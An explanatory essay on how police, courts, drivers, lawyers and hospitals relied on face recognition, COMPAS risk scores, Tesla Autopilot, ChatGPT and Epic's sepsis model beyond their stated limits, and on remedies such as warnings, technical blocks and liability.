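When police upload a photo of an unknown suspect, face recognition software returns the most similar faces in a database. Vendors and police forces call these results *investigative leads*, meaning reasons to look into someone, not evidence that they committed the crime. Clearview AI, which sells searches of more than 50 billion online photos, includes this limit in its terms of March 2026, reproduced in the City of North Port's *Notice of Intent to Award a Sole/Single Source Procurement* (2026). Under these terms, the product is "neither designed, nor intended, to be used as a sole-source system" for identifying people, and customers must verify results before relying on them in any legal process. In an older *Code of Conduct*, Clearview also forbids users to treat the product as a single source.

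The North Port file also contains a sales affidavit in which Clearview claims over 99% accuracy for all demographic groups. According to a footnote, this refers to NIST tests, mostly on visa, border and mugshot photos. In its terms, Clearview guarantees no particular accuracy and warns that a poor photo can reduce it. Officers must first take a training course and can read the terms when they log in, but a judge who signs an arrest warrant sees neither the course nor the terms.

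Robert Dillon, a crab fisherman from Fort Myers, Florida, is suing over an arrest that followed a search with a different system. The ACLU, a civil liberties group, gives his side in the *First Amended Complaint* (2026) it filed for him. In November 2023, a man tried to lure a child out of a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach. The local police had a written order that face recognition results were "strictly investigative leads". The Jacksonville sheriff's office ran a search on their behalf. It uses a system called FACES with algorithms from the company Idemia, according to Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest based on false FRT match sparks lawsuit from Florida man*. A sergeant reported that Dillon was "a 93% match on facial features".

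The investigating officer quoted the 93% in his warrant application. According to the complaint, he left out that:

- the restaurant manager had called the suspect a regular customer, while Dillon lived more than 300 miles away
- licence plate readers had not recorded Dillon's vehicles in the county around that date
- Dillon had denied everything and described a scar from his hairline to his nose
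- the department's own order treated a match as no more than a lead

A judge signed the warrant, and a deputy arrested Dillon in August 2024. He spent a night in jail, and prosecutors later dropped the case.

The 93% is the software's similarity score for the two faces, not the probability that they belong to the same person. Suppose that only one stranger's photo in a million would score 93 or more against the suspect's picture. FACES held 38.5 million images in 2022, so a search would return about 38 photos of innocent people. Even if the suspect's photo was also in the database, a candidate picked at random from that list would have about a 1 in 39 chance of being the suspect.

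As a further check, the police showed the manager six photos, including Dillon's, and she picked him. But the software had chosen Dillon because he resembled the suspect, and the police had chosen the other five men because they resembled Dillon. So he was likely to look most like the man she remembered, whether or not he was guilty. The ACLU counts 15 publicly known wrongful arrests after face recognition searches in the United States, and in more than half of them a witness picked the wrong person from such a line-up.

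A correct match can also mislead police. Angela Lipps, from Tennessee, spent more than five months in custody over a bank fraud in Fargo, North Dakota, a city she says she has never visited. Police in neighbouring West Fargo had searched for a match to the photo on a fake ID that a suspect had used. According to MPR News' *Fargo police chief apologizes for mistakes in AI-aided arrest* (2026), Fargo's detectives wrongly assumed that their colleagues had also searched for a match to the woman in the surveillance pictures. The police chief pointed out that the person pictured on a fake ID may not be the person carrying it. Reason's *Fargo Police Refuse To Apologize To Tennessee Grandma* (2026) reports that a detective did compare the video with Lipps's driving licence and social media photos, but this was also a judgement about how similar two faces looked.

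The chief called the case "a big training issue", according to Prairie Public's *Fargo PD's use of facial recognition technology is now under review* (2026). Lipps's lawyers say the police skipped basic investigative work. Fargo's interim chief later conceded that the investigation "could have been more complete" but told A&E that prosecutors might refile the charges.

Other departments have also treated a lead as proof. *Arrested by AI* (The Washington Post, 2025) reports that 15 of the 23 police departments with sufficiently detailed records had arrested people without any independent evidence linking them to the crime, in most cases against their own policies. Police reply that the technology has helped them solve difficult cases. A Kentucky prosecutor told the newspaper that officers must be allowed to use common sense when they compare photos.

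Jacksonville Beach's order explained what a match was but not what officers had to do before seeking a warrant. The Fargo Police Department's *Facial Recognition Technology Use* (2026), issued after the Lipps case, is more practical. It requires officers to record how many leads a search produced and what else supports the identification, requires a supervisor to review the case before it goes to a prosecutor, and bans the use of another police force's software. It doesn't state whether a line-up counts as independent evidence, whereas Detroit and Indiana prohibit arrests based only on a match and a line-up, a rule that would probably have prevented Dillon's arrest.

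### COMPAS: cautions in the judge's file

COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores the risk of reoffending, also assesses needs such as treatment. Its developer has said he did not design it for sentencing. In Wisconsin, Eric Loomis pleaded guilty to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The report prepared for his sentencing contained three COMPAS bar charts, all showing high risk. It also included a warning that judges should not use the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long.

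The judge therefore received the caution and the scores in the same document. He still cited the risk assessment among his reasons for ruling out probation, and sentenced Loomis to six years in prison. Loomis appealed, partly because the company kept its method secret, which prevented him from checking how much weight each input carried. According to a summary by Midpage, the state replied that he had seen his scores and his answers to the questionnaire and could correct any errors.

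In the Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the justices upheld the sentence. The trial judge had given other reasons and said that he would have imposed the same sentence without COMPAS, which nobody can test. But they required every future report with COMPAS scores to include written cautions:

- the company keeps secret how it weighs the factors
- the scores identify groups of high-risk offenders, not particular individuals
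- some studies have raised questions about whether the scores are biased against minorities
- nobody had yet validated the scores on Wisconsin's population
- the tool was developed for decisions about treatment, supervision and parole, not for sentencing

The vendor, equivant, titled its report on the ruling *Wisconsin vs. Loomis*, followed by "Court Affirms the Use of COMPAS in Sentencing". The headline is accurate, since the justices allowed judges to consider the scores if they observed the limitations. It also shows how a use the tool was not built for can become accepted.

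The new cautions are better than the old one because they give reasons, but a judge still can't tell from a warning that "some studies have raised questions" how much to discount a high score. Leaving the risk charts out of sentencing reports would enforce the limit, and prison and probation staff could still use them after sentencing. The drawback is that judges could no longer use a low score to keep someone out of prison, which the Loomis ruling permits.

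### Autopilot on a road outside its limits

Tesla's Autopilot keeps a car in its lane and at a set distance from the car ahead. In the 2019 owner's manual, Tesla warned that the steering function was only for highways and limited-access roads, and only for drivers who gave the road their full attention. These limits form part of Autopilot's operational design domain. Drivers could read the manual on the car's touchscreen, and they got a message to keep their hands on the wheel each time they switched on the steering function.

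In April 2019, George McGee was using Autopilot on a two-lane rural road in Key Largo, Florida. He pressed the accelerator, overriding a 45 mph limit and raising his speed to 62 mph, then dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car went through a stop sign and hit a parked SUV, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injuring Dillon Angulo. The two sides disagreed in court about whether McGee had read the manual.

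The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) sets out the evidence. McGee knew that the car wasn't self-driving and that stopping at signs was his job, but he expected it to stop for a parked car. In three months, Autopilot had locked him out 23 times for inattention, and he had often pulled over, put the car in park, and restarted it to get Autopilot back. Tesla recorded this without significantly restricting his use.

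After a fatal crash in 2016, the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents but can't make rules, advised carmakers to restrict driver-assistance systems to the conditions they were designed for. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which regulates car safety, later found that the controls on Tesla's Autopilot "did not sufficiently ensure driver attention and appropriate use", and that its name could make people trust it too much. Tesla responded with a recall, but still didn't restrict Autopilot to the roads it was designed for.

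Tesla expected drivers to follow the warnings in the car and the manual, Fortune (2025) reported. The judge let the claim of inadequate warning go to trial, partly because drivers might struggle to find the risks in a touchscreen manual, according to Stempel (2025), in *Tesla Fails to End Florida Lawsuit Over Fatal Model S Crash*. In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible. It awarded $42.6 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages, and the judge upheld the award in February 2026, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). A jury had cleared Tesla in an earlier trial over a fatal crash in which the driver had been drinking. This was the first time the victim was a third party, according to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*. Benavides Leon had never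 agreed to Tesla's warnings or had a chance to follow them.

The appeal was still pending in the summer of 2026. Business groups argue in the *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) that no car on sale in 2019 would have prevented the crash, that restricting Autopilot by location was not industry practice then, and that such verdicts discourage new safety features. According to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*, Florida, Alabama and Georgia also ask the court to overturn the verdict or, failing that, to cap punitive damages at three times the compensation, or about $128 million.

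Blocking Autopilot on that road was probably feasible. The car could at least roughly distinguish highways and limited-access roads from other roads, since it already applied its 45 mph limit only on the others. It is less certain that a block would have saved anyone. The victims' own experts accepted that a block would not have stopped McGee from accelerating, and that he might have reached for his phone in any car. One of them thought the later recall would probably have prevented the crash, because McGee would probably have lost access to Autopilot that day. This argument seems stronger, because a suspension would have responded to his behaviour as well as to the road.

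### ChatGPT and the invented quotations

In its 2023 usage policies, OpenAI told users not to rely on its models as a sole source of legal advice. Its later terms require users to check output for accuracy before using or sharing it. The ordinary chat window also shows a short reminder that ChatGPT can make mistakes.

In *Noland v. Land of the Free* (2025), a California appeal court fined a lawyer $10,000 after he filed an opening brief in which 21 of the 23 quotations from cases were invented. He had written drafts of his briefs, used ChatGPT to improve them, and run the results through other AI tools to look for errors, but he hadn't read the cases cited in the final version. He said he had not known that AI systems often make up legal sources. The court also sent its opinion to the state bar. It refused to award the opposing lawyers their costs for the fabrications because they hadn't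 noticed them either.

The chat window shows the same reminder for a dinner recipe and a court brief, so users can easily stop noticing it. A message that appeared only when the output contained a legal citation would be harder to ignore. Better still, software could look up each quotation in a database of court decisions and mark the ones it couldn't find. The lawyer's second round of AI checks was no substitute for this because it didn't reliably compare the quotations with the real decisions. Current models invent fewer sources than the tools he used, but a lawyer can still verify a quotation only by checking it against the original decision.

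### The Epic sepsis model: the right use, the wrong figures

Epic Systems, which makes the patient record software used by many US hospitals, supplied a model that warns staff when a patient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic told customers that the model had an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83. The AUC is the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen patient with sepsis higher than one without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

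*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong et al., 2021) reports an AUC of 0.63 for Epic's sepsis model across 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital. At an alert threshold within Epic's recommended range, the model flagged 18% of all stays but missed 67% of those with sepsis. Only 12% of the flagged patients had sepsis, so staff would have had to assess about eight of them to find one case.

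Epic objected that the researchers had not tuned the model, as hospitals need to before using it, and had chosen a threshold low enough to produce many alerts. A higher threshold would have produced fewer false alarms but missed more patients. It would not have changed the AUC of 0.63, which is calculated across all thresholds.

Part of the gap may come from when researchers measure accuracy. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran et al., 2024) reports an AUC of 0.87 at the same hospital for predictions from the whole stay, but 0.62 for only those made before patients met the criteria for sepsis. Doctors who suspect sepsis order tests and drugs, and a model can use those orders as signs of the disease, so its warning may come after treatment has started, when it is of little use to the doctor.

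Nobody in this case ignored an exclusion. An explanation of a single alert could have been accurate without revealing the problem. Hospitals could have found it by running the model for a few months with the alerts hidden from staff and comparing its scores with what happened to the patients. Epic has since released a version that hospitals can train on their own data, but they would still need to test it on patients whose data wasn't used in training.

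### Warnings that leave no record

Case reports can't show how often warnings work. If an officer reads that a match is only a lead, checks an alibi and drops the suspect, there is no arrest or lawsuit to report. West Fargo's police had the same match to Lipps as Fargo's police, but charged nobody in their own case because they lacked evidence. That decision is publicly known only because the Fargo case went wrong.

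The number of known failures is also a poor guide to which organisations are careless. Suppose one police force runs 10,000 searches and makes five wrongful arrests, while another runs 100 searches and makes one. The first will appear in the news more often, although the second makes mistakes at 20 times the rate. Few police forces keep records of their searches, and the Washington Post found that only seven states had a law explicitly requiring police and prosecutors to disclose them. Some wrongful arrests may also be missing from the count because the accused person pleaded guilty.

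Vendors often have data that could help measure use outside the stated limits. Tesla recorded McGee's lockouts, so it could presumably also calculate what share of Autopilot driving takes place on excluded roads, and whether that share falls after the on-screen message is changed. Clearview keeps a log of searches, but it would need outcomes from police to know how many searches led to an arrest without other evidence.

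### Text, training or a technical block

Vendors, deployers and courts have tried several remedies in these cases.

| Remedy | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Clearer text | Wisconsin's cautions on COMPAS | The judge still sees the score and decides how much it counts |
| Training | Clearview's course for users, and Fargo's new training | It may not reach the prosecutor or judge who relies on the result |
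| Warning at the moment of use | Tesla's message about keeping hands on the wheel | People get used to a message that appears every time |
| Technical block | Autopilot's lockout of inattentive drivers | McGee could undo it by parking and restarting |
| Contract terms | Clearview's right to audit and suspend customers | The vendor may never hear of the misuse, and loses income if it acts |
| Liability | The verdict against Tesla | It comes years after the harm, and an appeal may reverse it |

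A block works best when the software can detect the excluded use. Tesla's cars could identify types of road, and a face recognition system could reject photos that are too dark or blurred. But an error in the map could switch off Autopilot on a permitted road, and a strict quality filter could reject the only photo of a kidnapper. Vendors could allow exceptions for such cases if users must give a reason and someone reviews it.

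Software can't easily block a use that happens after it has delivered its result. Clearview can't tell whether an officer will go on to check an alibi, and a judge who sees a COMPAS chart can still give it too much weight. Limits like these have to be checked at the next decision. A warrant form could ask what evidence links the suspect to the crime apart from the match and any line-up, and a judge could refuse to sign if the answer is blank. The officer wouldn't have to remember a training course, and someone outside the investigation would have a chance to notice what is missing.

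The same distinction applies to the loan score. A bank can block scores for self-employed applicants, but it can't block overreliance, such as a loan officer approving every high score without opening the file. To catch that, it would have to check a sample of the officer's decisions.

Liability can lead to better rules as well as compensation. Detroit paid $300,000 to Robert Williams, whom its police had wrongly arrested, and agreed to require independent evidence before officers seek a warrant against someone identified by AI. In Louisiana, a sheriff's office paid $200,000 after the wrongful arrest of Randal Reid. Biometric Update reports that after the arrest, but before the payment, its deputy chief reminded commanders that a match was only a lead. The Detroit agreement is more useful to future suspects because their lawyers can ask to see the independent evidence.
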